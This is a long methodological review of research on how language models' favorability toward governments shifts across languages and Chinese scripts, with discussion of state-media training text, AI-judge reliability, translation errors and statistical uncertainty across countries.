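DeepSeek V4 Pro also illustrates a limit of using English as the reference. In *Model Audit*, the team's new Chinese–English comparison, it was the most pro-China model tested in both languages, yet its Chinese answers about China were more favorable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons. Its English answers called the legal system "fundamentally fair and just," which left little room for the Chinese answers to be more favorable. As in the simple model of mixing, a small gap between the languages went with a strong tilt in both. The team discovered this only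 by comparing different models' answers in the same language.

All these replications come from the original team and use the same basic design. The closest independent evidence comes from *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), which had 11 models write in 16 languages about 14 topics such as immigration, gender and democracy. For each topic, a model argued for one side, then for the other, and then wrote neutrally. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the two arguments. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this position, and the choice of model for 12%. The mean correlation between one model's pattern and the average of the other ten was 0.61.

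This similarity between models from nine developers suggests a common cause, and shared web text is an obvious candidate. But all the models received the same translated prompts, so Amayuelas and colleagues can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of the translation's wording. The study by Waight and colleagues has the same weakness.

Amayuelas and colleagues found that very little of the language effect was a uniform lean across topics, which makes it less likely that some languages are simply more positive about everything. They also found that 88% of all the variation came from differences between prompts for the same model, language and topic, so differently worded questions might give noticeably different rates for individual countries. They did not ask about governments as such or test whether the differences between languages follow press freedom.

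Models seem to change their assessments much less when they have to give a score. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate the strength of the state and of society throughout countries' histories, and repeated this with translated prompts for five countries. Translating the prompts typically changed the ratings by 0.3 to 0.5 points on the scoring rubric, less than the differences between models. The models often reasoned in English whatever the language of the prompt, which may be why the ratings changed so little.

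This does not necessarily contradict the results of Waight and colleagues. A favorability rate measures how often one answer is more favorable than the other, not by how much. If Turkish answers are usually slightly more favorable than English ones, the rate could be 80% even though numerical ratings of the answers would barely differ.

### What the 70% rule does not measure

The rule is meant to select languages in which one country's media have a dominant influence, but it counts speakers rather than the text that models learn from. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the text more directly in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb, a public collection of web pages cleaned for training language models, for pages from state media websites. They defined state media broadly, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and labeled each outlet as controlled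 or editorially independent.

State media supplied 8.3% of the pages in Turkmen, 5.3% in Kazakh, 3.4% in Turkish, and 7.0% in Serbian in the Latin alphabet. Almost all of the Serbian state-media pages came from controlled outlets. The share was also high in Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of that 7.7% came from independent broadcasters, so a large state presence in a language doesn't imply favorable coverage. The corresponding countries all pass the 70% rule, which therefore doesn't distinguish languages in which state outlets are prominent from those in which they are marginal.

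These shares are imperfect measures of a government's influence. They count state media from every country, including foreign broadcasters. Li and colleagues class the US-funded Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty as controlled, though it reports critically on several governments in Central Asia. The shares also leave out state text that other websites copy. Li and colleagues found that state media sites supplied 0.2% of Chinese pages. In a different corpus, Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of Chinese documents overlapped substantially with state-coordinated text. Only 12% of these overlapping documents came from a known government or news site.

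The English reference also contains state text. Li and colleagues found 1.68 million pages of Vietnamese state media in English and 1.22 million in all other languages combined. For South African state media, they found 3.75 million pages in English and 21,300 in other languages. The counts include repeated copies of some pages, and state media make up well under 1% of all English web text. But Vietnamese state media could be a considerable part of the English text about Vietnam's courts or local elections, which few foreign journalists cover. In that case, the comparison would understate their influence.

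Exclusivity also doesn't measure how many of a country's citizens use the language. Most Afrikaans speakers live in South Africa, but most South Africans speak another language at home, and much of the national press is in English. An Afrikaans answer about the government may therefore reflect the outlook of a minority. If that minority is unusually critical of the government, South Africa would combine a fairly free press with a low favorability rate, as expected, but for a reason unrelated to press freedom.

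Hindi has the opposite problem. It is the first language of fewer than half of Indians and dominates in the north, where the governing BJP is strongest. Hindi text could favor the government because many people who write in Hindi do. India would then fit the pattern too, with a low press-freedom score and a high favorability rate, even if the state had no influence over what people wrote.

Other cases depend on definitions. More native speakers of Urdu live in India than in Pakistan, so Urdu can meet the 70% threshold for Pakistan only if second-language speakers count. Serbian meets it only because Ethnologue lists Croatian and Bosnian separately, though speakers of the three understand one another easily and a model can learn from all of them. Tajik raises a similar question because it is closely related to the Persian of Iran but uses the Cyrillic alphabet.

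The threshold is a judgment call. The team estimates that about 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so a slightly stricter rule would have excluded the country at the center of their argument. None of the robustness checks they list for study 6 varies the threshold. They have some evidence from a separate audit of vaccine schedules that exclusivity matters. A direct test would replace the share of speakers with the share of a language's web text that comes from the country, or the share that its government influences.

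### What else varies with press freedom

Waight and colleagues call the cross-national result correlational, and the countries differ in more than press freedom. The ten countries with the least press freedom all lie wholly or mostly in Asia, and four of them have Turkic languages. Ten of the 11 countries with the most press freedom are in Europe. Comparing these groups also means comparing poorer countries with richer ones, and languages distant from English with several related to it. Any of these differences could affect how a model writes about a country.

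The amount of training text is a less convincing alternative explanation. Models might be cruder or more flattering in languages they know poorly, but those languages are not concentrated in unfree countries. Estonian, Latvian and Icelandic have few speakers, but their countries have free media, while Hindi, Indonesian, Turkish and Vietnamese have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers in countries with much less press freedom.

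The relationship is harder to interpret because Waight and colleagues use press-freedom scores from 2022 and 2023, while the web text in a model's training data accumulated over many years. Where conditions for journalists worsened, as in Türkiye, some of the text dates from a freer period. This mismatch would probably weaken the relationship, so it can't easily explain why the relationship is strong.

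Differences in script could exaggerate the link between low press freedom and large gaps between answers in the national language and in English. All 11 countries with satisfactory or good press freedom use the Latin alphabet, as English does, while five of the ten with the least press freedom mainly use another script. If political slant transfers between scripts as poorly as facts did in tests by Bandarkar and colleagues, script alone would widen the gaps in some of the unfree countries. The 16 countries in the problematic category can be used to check this because they have fairly similar press-freedom scores but different scripts. Seven use the Latin alphabet, eight use other scripts, and Serbia uses both Latin and Cyrillic. If the gaps are as large with the Latin alphabet as with other scripts, script is unlikely to explain the wider pattern.

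## Measuring favorability and drawing conclusions from few countries

Producing a favorability rate takes several steps, and an error at any of them could create a difference between languages or hide one. Waight and colleagues used GPT-4o for nearly all the steps in their 37-country comparison. It translated, named the leaders, and judged the answers of both GPT models, including its own. Claude 3 Opus judged the answers of the two Claude models. Errors from one model may all skew the results in the same direction, so they may not cancel out over thousands of comparisons as unrelated errors tend to.

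Mistakes in naming leaders are less worrying than mistakes in translation or judging, because the same name goes into both versions of a question. A wrong name changes whom the result is about but doesn't favor either language.

### Political words in translation

Twelve of the questions about each country ask whether it has a particular kind of political system. Three use a form of "democracy", and the other nine use variants of "dictatorship", "autocracy", "authoritarian" and "totalitarian". These words are hard to translate because languages distinguish between these concepts differently. In Chinese, for example, the usual word for "authoritarian", *weiquan*, reverses the two characters of *quanwei*, "authoritative", so a translator that confuses them turns a criticism into something close to praise.

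A milder word could push the result in either direction. A model might be more likely to answer yes, and if GPT-4o then translated the answer back as "yes, it is authoritarian", the answer would count against the country. But a milder question might get a milder answer, which would count in the country's favor.

The back-translation test that Waight and colleagues used to select languages would probably miss many of these errors. It compared whole sentences, and two sentences that differ in one word usually score as close in meaning, even if that word is crucial to the question. The test also covered only questions, not answers. The placebo questions don't help much either, since only four of the 30 in each language were about a country as a whole. Two of those were about the United States, which a model is unlikely to call a dictatorship, however mild the language's word for "dictatorship"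 is.

The word "democracy" raises a different problem, because in official Chinese usage a one-party state can be a democracy. After additional training on scripted Chinese news, the open model in the team's experiment answered that China's system "fully reflects people's democracy". If a Chinese answer uses the word in this sense and GPT-4o translates it literally, an English reader gets a more favorable impression than the facts in the answer support. Whether this is a measurement error depends on what the study is meant to measure. State media has affected the model's vocabulary, but the model may still give the same account of how elections work. More concrete questions, such as whether an opposition party could win the next national election, would help separate changes in vocabulary from changes in that account.

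### Translated answers

GPT-4o's translations of the answers could introduce errors too. Suppose that they soften criticism. When the judge reads in English, the softened text is the target-language answer, which then looks kinder than it was. When the judge reads in the target language, the softened text is the English answer, so the target-language answer looks harsher by comparison. Let *a* be the number of points that the first error adds to the favorability rate and *b* the number that the second takes away:

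rate when the judge reads English = true rate + a

rate when the judge reads the target language = true rate − b

average = true rate + (a − b)/2

The errors cancel if they are equally large. With a = 10 and b = 4, the average is 3 points too high.

Waight and colleagues also report the two rates separately. For the GPT models they were very similar, which suggests that both errors were small. But the rates would also agree if translation into English softened answers and translation out of English sharpened them. With a = 10 and b = −10, both rates would be 10 points too high. The agreement is also less reassuring because GPT-4o both translated and judged the answers. If it misinterprets an Uzbek word, it may make the same mistake in both roles.

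For the Claude models, the relationship with press freedom was somewhat weaker when the judge read the target language. Softening could explain this, because answers about unfree countries contain more criticism to soften. The judge might also read Turkmen or Tajik poorly and therefore choose more or less at random. A preference for original over translated prose is a less likely explanation, since it would shift the rates in free and unfree countries by similar amounts.

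### Random and one-sided errors by AI judges

An AI judge's errors can hide a difference or create one, depending on whether they are one-sided. Let p be the true share of pairs in which the target-language answer is kinder. Let m be the chance that the judge misses this when it is true, and f the chance that it picks the target-language answer when the English one is kinder. Then

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

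If m and f are both 20%, a true rate of 80% appears as 68%, while a true rate of 50% stays at 50%. Balanced errors therefore make differences look smaller. But if m is 10% and f is 30%, the judge's errors alone make a true rate of 50% appear as 60%. To produce the relationship with press freedom, this imbalance would have to grow as press freedom falls.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how consistent AI judges are across 25 languages. They gave five models correct answers to the same tasks in different languages, so a reliable judge should have reached the same verdict each time. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if verdicts agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. The average was about 0.3, and agreement was particularly poor in languages with little training text. The version of GPT-4o that Waight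 and colleagues used was generally the most consistent, with kappas from 0.17 to 0.54 for yes-or-no verdicts.

These figures make the judges look less consistent than they were. On one reading test, GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.37. A judge with that acceptance rate would agree with itself about 85% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.37 means that its verdicts in two languages matched about 91% of the time. Fu and Liu also had the judges assess one answer at a time. In the 37-country study, a judge compares two answers in the same language, so it matters less if the judge is stricter in Thai than in English, because the strictness applies to both answers. However, Fu and Liu tested only five of the ten main languages from the countries with the least press freedom. They left out Urdu, Tajik, Turkmen, Kazakh and Uzbek, and judges have relatively little text to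 learn from in all of these except Urdu.

Researchers often skip human checks in such languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) surveyed 33 papers. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language, but not always in a language where the judge's reliability was in doubt. One paper built a judge for five languages and checked it against people only in English. The survey also describes common leanings of AI judges, including preferences for longer answers and for text they wrote themselves. If models write less in languages they know poorly, a preference for length could favor the English answers and so hide some of the slant in a language like Turkmen.

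To check whether the choice of judge mattered, Waight and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the Claude answers again. The results were very similar to those from Opus, so they don't depend on a peculiarity of Opus. The team reports no test in which Claude judged the GPT answers. But the original Claude results show the pattern without GPT-4o as the judge, so GPT-4o's leanings as a judge can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o was still the translator in every version, and the two judges may share some leanings because they were trained on much of the same web text.

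Another check compared counting the judge's choices with averaging its probabilities. The judge answers A or B, and GPT models also report the probability of each letter. If the judge gave the target-language answer a probability of 51% in every pair, counting choices could produce a favorability rate of 100%, while averaging the probabilities would give 51%. The two methods gave very similar results for the GPT models, so the rates don't come from a large number of near-ties. The check can't be run on Claude models, which don't provide these probabilities, and it can't detect a judge that is confidently wrong.

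Questions with a definite answer don't need a judge. In their audit of vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues asked at how many months a child should get a particular dose, and compared the answer with the country's official schedule. They translated the questions with Google Translate rather than GPT-4o. When a country's recommended age differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's age an estimated 16.8% of the time if 98% of the language's speakers live there, and 8% of the time if 60% do. This evidence that national text can affect answers doesn't depend on anyone's idea of favorability, although it concerns medicine rather than politics.

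### Correcting the judge with human labels

People can correct an AI judge without reading every pair of answers. Egami and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a method called design-based supervised learning, which combines many AI labels with a smaller number of human ones. For pairs of answers, it works as follows:

1. The AI judge labels every pair, with 1 if the target-language answer is kinder and 0 if the English one is.
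2. The researchers draw a random sample in which each pair has a known probability π of selection, and people label the sampled pairs.
3. A statistical model learns from the sample to predict the human label from the AI label and other features of the pair. Call this prediction g.
4. The researchers calculate a corrected label for every pair, g + (R/π)(Y − g), and use it in their analysis. Y is the human label, and R is 1 if people labeled the pair and 0 if they did not.

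Dividing by π weights each checked pair to account for the pairs that nobody checked. If people labeled one pair in five, each error they find counts five times. With this weighting, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise, but the corrected labels are still right on average.

Suppose that a judge picks the target-language answer in 720 of 1,000 pairs, and people check a random 200 of the 1,000. In that sample, the judge chose the target-language answer 140 times and people chose it 124 times. This example uses the judge's own labels as the predictions to keep the arithmetic simple. The judge's 16 extra picks in the sample scale up to 80 across all the pairs, and subtracting those 80 gives a corrected rate of 64% instead of 72%.

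Egami and colleagues found that, across 18 text-classification tasks, the method had little bias and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But the method assumes that the human labels are accurate, and accurate labels are hard to get for a judgment as loose as which answer reflects better on a country.

Waight and colleagues applied the method to their Chinese–English comparison, using the majority vote of three research assistants as the human label, and the estimates hardly changed. The researchers did not apply it to the 37 countries, so the human check covers Chinese, which has plenty of training text, but none of the languages where the judge is most likely to make mistakes.

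A full check would need readers of 37 languages. An easier check would show English speakers the English versions of randomly chosen pairs from every country. This would test the judge but not the translations. The sample should include countries at every level of press freedom, because an error that varies with press freedom would be the most damaging.

### How often an answer is kinder, and by how much

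A favorability rate counts how often an answer is kinder, not by how much, so even a perfectly measured rate can rank countries misleadingly. Imagine scoring every answer for tone and subtracting the English score from the target-language score. If these differences follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the favorability rate is the share of the curve above zero:

favorability rate = Φ(μ/σ),

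where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The rate depends on how large the average difference is compared with its spread. If answers about one country are kinder by 0.2 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate is 84%. If answers about another are kinder by 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1, it is 69%. The second country has the larger average slant and the lower rate.

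The relationship with press freedom could therefore reflect how uniform the answers are as well as how slanted they are. Scoring each answer separately would help distinguish the two. Waight and colleagues did this in their training experiment, where GPT-4o also rated whether each individual answer reflected positively on China. The results were similar to those from the paired comparisons.

### The uncertainty in one country's rate

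With n independent questions and a true rate of p, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 134 questions and a true rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, so a rate of 56% for one country is compatible with no difference between the languages. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, which makes 268 judgments, but the two judgments of a pair are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a margin of about 6 points, which is too small.

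The questions aren't fully independent either. The 84 about institutions reuse seven templates, and some of the institutions overlap, such as "legal system" and "legal institutions". If GPT-4o consistently mistranslates "corrupt", the error affects 12 questions at once. For equal groups of m questions whose results have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

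Assuming, only for illustration, a correlation of 0.2 within groups of 12, the factor is 3.2, and the margin for the 84 institution questions rises from 10.7 to about 19 points. Small differences between countries, such as whether Kazakhstan ranks above Uzbekistan, therefore mean little.

### Why more questions do not add countries

The main claim is about the relationship across countries, and its uncertainty depends mostly on how many countries there are. Only ten of the 37 fall into the two categories with the least press freedom. Let C be the number of countries in a group, n the number of questions per country, σ² the variance between questions within a country, and τ² the variance between the countries' true rates. The variance of the group's average is then

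τ²/C + σ²/(Cn).

Asking more questions reduces only the second term. Suppose the true rates vary between countries with a standard deviation of 10 points, and σ is 50 points, its value when the rate is near 50%. For ten countries with 134 questions each, the standard error of the average is 3.4 points. Doubling the questions per country lowers it to 3.3, but doubling the countries lowers it to 2.4.

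A calculation that treats questions as independent ignores variation between countries and produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. Clustered standard errors address this by treating each country as a unit. The calculation adds up the errors within each country before squaring the totals, so errors in the same direction increase the estimated uncertainty, while errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When Waight and colleagues clustered by country, the differences between the press-freedom categories remained.

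That is the right correction, but it tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters, and the five categories contain between four and 16 countries each. A simple alternative is to reduce each country to one rate, then shuffle the press-freedom scores among the 37 countries thousands of times. If shuffled scores almost never produce a relationship as strong as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This test doesn't need many countries, but it assumes they are independent of one another.

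Adding models doesn't solve the problem. Four models that agree about Turkmenistan still provide evidence about one country.

### Countries with a common history

In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared the marriage customs of several hundred societies. Francis Galton objected that the societies might not be independent cases. If neighboring societies had inherited a custom from the same ancestors, counting each society separately would exaggerate the evidence.

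By a rough count, the ten countries with the least press freedom amount to only about five independent cases. Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan were all Soviet republics and inherited similar institutions and political vocabulary. Türkiye has a different history, but Turkish is related to Turkmen, Uzbek and Kazakh, so models may carry associations from one language to another. India and Pakistan were under British rule together until 1947, and everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar. Only Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam are clearly separate cases. The six countries with the freest press are all Nordic or Baltic, so they are not six independent cases either.

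The correlation of −0.89 that Solomon Messing reported for current models is strong enough to make chance a poor explanation, even if the countries aren't fully independent. With 38 independent countries, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.80 to −0.94. If dependence reduced the 38 to the equivalent of only 12, it would run from about −0.65 to −0.97. But a translation error or some other influence that varies with press freedom could still explain the correlation.

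Recalculating the result with one country dropped at a time would show whether any single country strongly affects it. Dropping whole regions is a stricter test, since removing Turkmenistan alone leaves three similar countries. If the relationship disappeared without the four Central Asian countries, the finding would be mainly about Central Asia. Waight and colleagues report neither test, but their replication data are public, so others can run both.

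The reverse test, keeping one region and dropping the rest, may be even more informative. Ten of the 37 countries were part of the Soviet Union, and they cover all five levels of press freedom, from Estonia and Lithuania at the top to Tajikistan and Turkmenistan at the bottom. If favorability also falls as press freedom rises among these ten, a shared Soviet legacy can't explain it. But wealth, European Union membership, or other differences between the Baltic states and Central Asia still might.

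## Comparing scripts, dialects and encyclopedias within one language

Translation errors and habits of expression unrelated to the press can distort a comparison of Turkmen with English. These are smaller problems when two places with different governments share a language. People in mainland China and Taiwan write Mandarin with nearly the same grammar and much of the same vocabulary, but the Chinese government censors what mainlanders publish and cannot do so in Taiwan.

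Text from the two places is also easy to tell apart. The mainland adopted simplified forms of many characters in the 1950s, and Singapore and Malaysia use them too. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau kept the traditional forms. Computers store the two forms as different characters, so a model receives different input when Taiwan's name is written in Simplified Chinese (台湾) than in Traditional Chinese (台灣).

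Several things besides censorship still differ between the scripts:

- Models may split Traditional text into more tokens.
- The web has far more Simplified text.
- People in Beijing and Taipei would probably disagree about politics even if nobody censored them.
- A model may guess from the script where the user lives and answer accordingly.

### Word associations in two encyclopedias

Yang and Roberts (2021) used an early version of this design in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, which compared Chinese Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the Chinese search company Baidu. China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia since 2015. Baidu reviews every edit before publication, requires editors to register under their real names, and accepts only government outlets as sources on sensitive subjects. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the June Fourth movement, the 1989 protests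 in Beijing that the army crushed, Baidu Baike returned an error. Baidu Baike was still attractive as training data because it had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia.

Yang and Roberts used word embeddings that other researchers had trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, Word2Vec. It gives every word a list of 300 numbers, and words that tend to occur together get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, so the lean of a word t is

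lean(t) = average cos(t, positive words) − average cos(t, negative words).

The positive words were synonyms of stability and prosperity, because Chinese propaganda associates these with the Communist Party. The negative words were synonyms of chaos and decline, which it associates with Western democracy. For each topic, Yang and Roberts subtracted the average lean in Wikipedia from that in Baidu Baike and divided the difference by the standard deviation. They did the same with embeddings trained on the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper. Negative numbers mean the source was less favorable than Wikipedia.

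| Topic | Baidu Baike | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.43 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.81 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.44 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.51 |

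Baidu Baike mostly differed from Wikipedia in the same direction as the party's newspaper did, though its differences on elections, surveillance and historical events could be due to chance. The results for some topics depended on which positive and negative words were used. With a general dictionary of good and bad words, the difference on the Communist Party grew to 1.39, but the difference on freedom disappeared.

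Results for dissidents and others the party denounces were inconsistent. Baidu Baike associated them with chaos more than Wikipedia did, but the general dictionary gave the opposite result. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contained too little about these people. Wikipedia, though much smaller, had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 people. Deleting text about a person may therefore leave a model with few associations rather than hostile ones.

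Yang and Roberts then tested whether these differences affected a practical task. They labeled about 5,000 general news headlines as positive, negative or neutral and trained classifiers on them, each using the embeddings from one source. The main analysis left out the neutral headlines. They tested the classifiers on Google News headlines that contained the political words.

Compared with classifiers that used Wikipedia's embeddings, those that used Baidu Baike's rated headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the party praises more positively. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, wished Hong Kong the democracy that Taiwan has. A classifier with Baidu Baike's embeddings classified it as negative, while the human labelers and the classifier with Wikipedia's embeddings rated it positive. The classifiers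 did not differ consistently on headlines about surveillance, social control, historical events or the party itself.

The most accurate type of classifier, a small neural network, had an accuracy of about 82.8% with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the slant. The neural network showed smaller differences on the four democratic topics than the simplest type of classifier did. A model that learns more from its later training may depend less on the associations it started with.

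Since the algorithm and the labels were the same, the source text must have caused nearly all of the difference between the classifiers. Researchers cannot draw the same conclusion about a closed model. Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they cannot isolate censorship from the other reasons the encyclopedias differ. Censorship also affected Chinese Wikipedia, and they cite research finding that after an earlier block, in 2005, even users outside the mainland contributed less, apparently because they had lost readers. Chinese Wikipedia is therefore an imperfect guide to what Baidu Baike would contain if its editors could write freely.

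### Sensitive subjects in two scripts

Large models learn from many sources at once, so outsiders can't swap one encyclopedia for another in the training data. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), in *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs*, proposed switching the script of the prompt between Simplified and Traditional Chinese instead. They searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from 325. In a few trial prompts, the Simplified answers tended to omit human rights abuses that the Traditional answers described.

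The full study, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025), asked seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" 1,147 subjects, mostly terms that Chinese platforms censor and the names of political prisoners. It also asked about 491 ordinary nouns as a placebo comparison. It gave the models every prompt ten times in each script. Asked in Simplified Chinese about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in northwestern China, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. Asked in Traditional Chinese, it described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

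Ahmed and colleagues compared the scripts on four measures:

- how often the model refused to answer
- how opinionated its answers were, whether positive or negative
- how many answers a classifier labeled as censored, after learning to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia
- how strongly the answers associated the subjects with opinionated adjectives.

That makes 28 tests for the seven models. With Chinese prompts, 17 tests showed what the researchers count as evidence of censorship bias on the sensitive subjects, compared with eight on the ordinary nouns. They say this difference supports their hypothesis, but caution that cultural differences or the amount of text in each script could also contribute.

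The contrast is weaker than it looks because there were more than twice as many sensitive subjects as nouns, so a difference of the same size was more likely to reach statistical significance for the sensitive subjects. A better test would directly compare whether the gap between scripts is larger for sensitive subjects than for nouns. The researchers also counted a difference in refusals in either direction as evidence. In total, the models refused 9,835 Traditional prompts and 7,850 Simplified ones, which is hard to explain by mainland censorship.

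The classifier produced the clearest results, but they differed between models. GPT-4o and both Gemini models gave significantly more answers resembling censored text when asked in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese if the subject was sensitive, but not if it was an ordinary noun. The classifier labeled a substantial share of the two Claude models' Traditional answers as censored and almost none of their Simplified ones. Either Claude really differs from the others or the classifier responds to something besides censorship, such as an encyclopedic style.

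The researchers also asked questions in English and requested answers in either Simplified or Traditional Chinese. Six of the seven models were more opinionated about sensitive subjects in Traditional Chinese, so the script of the answer may matter even when the question is in English. But three of those six were also more opinionated about ordinary nouns.

### Regional words and names

A comparison of scripts works best if Traditional prompts draw mainly on text from places that use Traditional characters, but *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that they often don't. The researchers gave 11 models the definitions of 110 things that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, and asked for the word. A pineapple, for example, is *boluo* on the mainland and *fengli* in Taiwan. For about 38 of the terms, the average model repeatedly gave the mainland word when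 prompted in Traditional Chinese. It made the reverse mistake for only about four.

In public collections of text, the Taiwanese words that models replaced were relatively rare, even where the text was mainly in Traditional Chinese. Mainland text thus seems to influence Traditional answers much more than Taiwanese text influences Simplified ones. When Waight and colleagues trained the open model Llama 2 further, the Simplified text affected its Traditional answers too. This would make the gap between answers in the two scripts smaller than the difference between the two bodies of text, as in the simple model of mixing.

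In another test, Lyu and colleagues asked the models to choose the best-qualified employee from ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, with no other information. Most models favored the Taiwanese names, and the researchers tested several possible reasons:

- Matching the names for popularity made little difference, and for most models neither did a name's frequency in web text.
- Balancing men's and women's names reduced the preference somewhat but did not remove it.
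- Models tended to choose surnames whose characters they were also more likely to generate, and for most models these were Taiwanese surnames.
- When the choice was between the same names in different scripts, most models switched to favoring the Simplified versions. Only three names were available for this test.

Traditional versions of names also took more tokens in most models. Lyu and colleagues say they can't separate these causes, because the frequency of characters in the training data affects both how a model divides them into tokens and which ones it tends to choose. The reversal in the last test is a reason for caution in political comparisons, because it shows that script can change a model's choices where censorship has no obvious role.

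### Changing the script and nothing else

The strongest version of the design starts with a question in Traditional Chinese and uses a program to replace each character with its Simplified form. This keeps the words and their order the same and avoids translation errors. A program converting from Simplified to Traditional would sometimes have to guess which character the writer meant, because some Simplified characters correspond to several Traditional ones. For example, Simplified Chinese uses 丑 for both "ugly" and the hours from 1 to 3 a.m., whereas Traditional Chinese uses 醜 for "ugly" and 丑 for the hours.

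In *TMMLU+*, Tam, Pai and colleagues (2024) converted more than 20,000 Taiwanese exam questions from Traditional to Simplified Chinese. GPT-3.5 got 41.8% right in Traditional and 41.9% in Simplified, and Gemini Pro got 49.9% and 51.5%. These differences are small, so a large difference on political questions would be hard to attribute to a general inability to read one of the scripts. However, one model built for Taiwan fell from 21.3% to 16.0% after the conversion.

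Converting Taiwanese text to simplified characters changes the script but keeps the Taiwanese vocabulary. Tam and colleagues give the example of computer memory, which is 記憶體 in Taiwan and 内存 on the mainland. Conversion produces 记忆体, the Taiwanese word in simplified characters. If a model associates this word with Taiwan, its answer may draw less on mainland text than its answer to a question from a mainland writer would. The method isolates the effect of script and may understate the full difference between the regions.

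Researchers have applied conversion to questions about Taiwan's political status, which Beijing disputes. They started from a test in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) that used only one Chinese script. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, put ten questions to 17 models in English and in Traditional Chinese, and failed any answer that used certain Beijing phrases or did not acknowledge Taiwan's self-government. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each passed all ten questions in English and eight in Chinese, whereas DeepSeek Chat passed one in English and five in Chinese.

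Ten questions are too few to establish such differences. Only DeepSeek's difference reached statistical significance, and it is not significant under an exact version of the same test (p = 0.125). Ko suggested that prompts in Simplified characters might bring answers closer to Beijing's position, but did not test this.

Later tests supported the suggestion. By Ko's account, another researcher, Hsiao, converted statements from Traditional to Simplified characters and found that commercial models moved toward Beijing's position. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, then used the method on two models with public weights, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company NVIDIA and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from Alibaba's Qwen family. The test consisted of 22 pairs of opposing statements. In 16 of them, one statement agreed with Taiwan's position on its status and the other with Beijing's. Three more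 pairs were about the events of 1989, and three were placebo questions about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The models had to say whether each statement was true, and the score for a pair was

score = P(yes to Taiwan's side) − P(yes to Beijing's side).

For 1989, the documented record replaces Taiwan's side. A score of 1 means the model always accepts the first statement and rejects the second, and −1 means the reverse. The subtraction removes most of any general tendency to say yes. The answers are only yes or no, so no AI judge has to decide which of two texts is more favorable.

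| Model and topic | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, Taiwan's status | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Bolt, events of 1989 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Bolt, other countries | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, Taiwan's status | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, events of 1989 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, other countries | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

On Taiwan's status, the gap between Simplified and Traditional characters was 0.53 for Bolt (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.73) and 0.29 for Qwen. Bolt accepted the statement "Taiwan is part of the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified and 0.06 in Traditional. The gap on the placebo questions was at most 0.02.

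However, the placebo questions were easy. Nobody seriously disputes that Japan is a sovereign state, and scores near 1 leave little room for a gap. A harder comparison would use a territorial dispute that Chinese media rarely cover, perhaps Western Sahara. If answers in the two scripts matched there too, we could be more confident that the gap comes from text about Taiwan.

Bolt's answers also depended on the wording. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the name that Taiwan's government uses, Bolt's probability of accepting Beijing's claim in Simplified Chinese fell from 0.91 to 0.23. Beijing's media constantly say that Taiwan is part of China but have little reason to say so about a republic they consider defunct. The model may have learned a familiar sentence more than a consistent position. Still, across all 16 pairs, the gap between scripts fell only from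 0.53 to 0.49.

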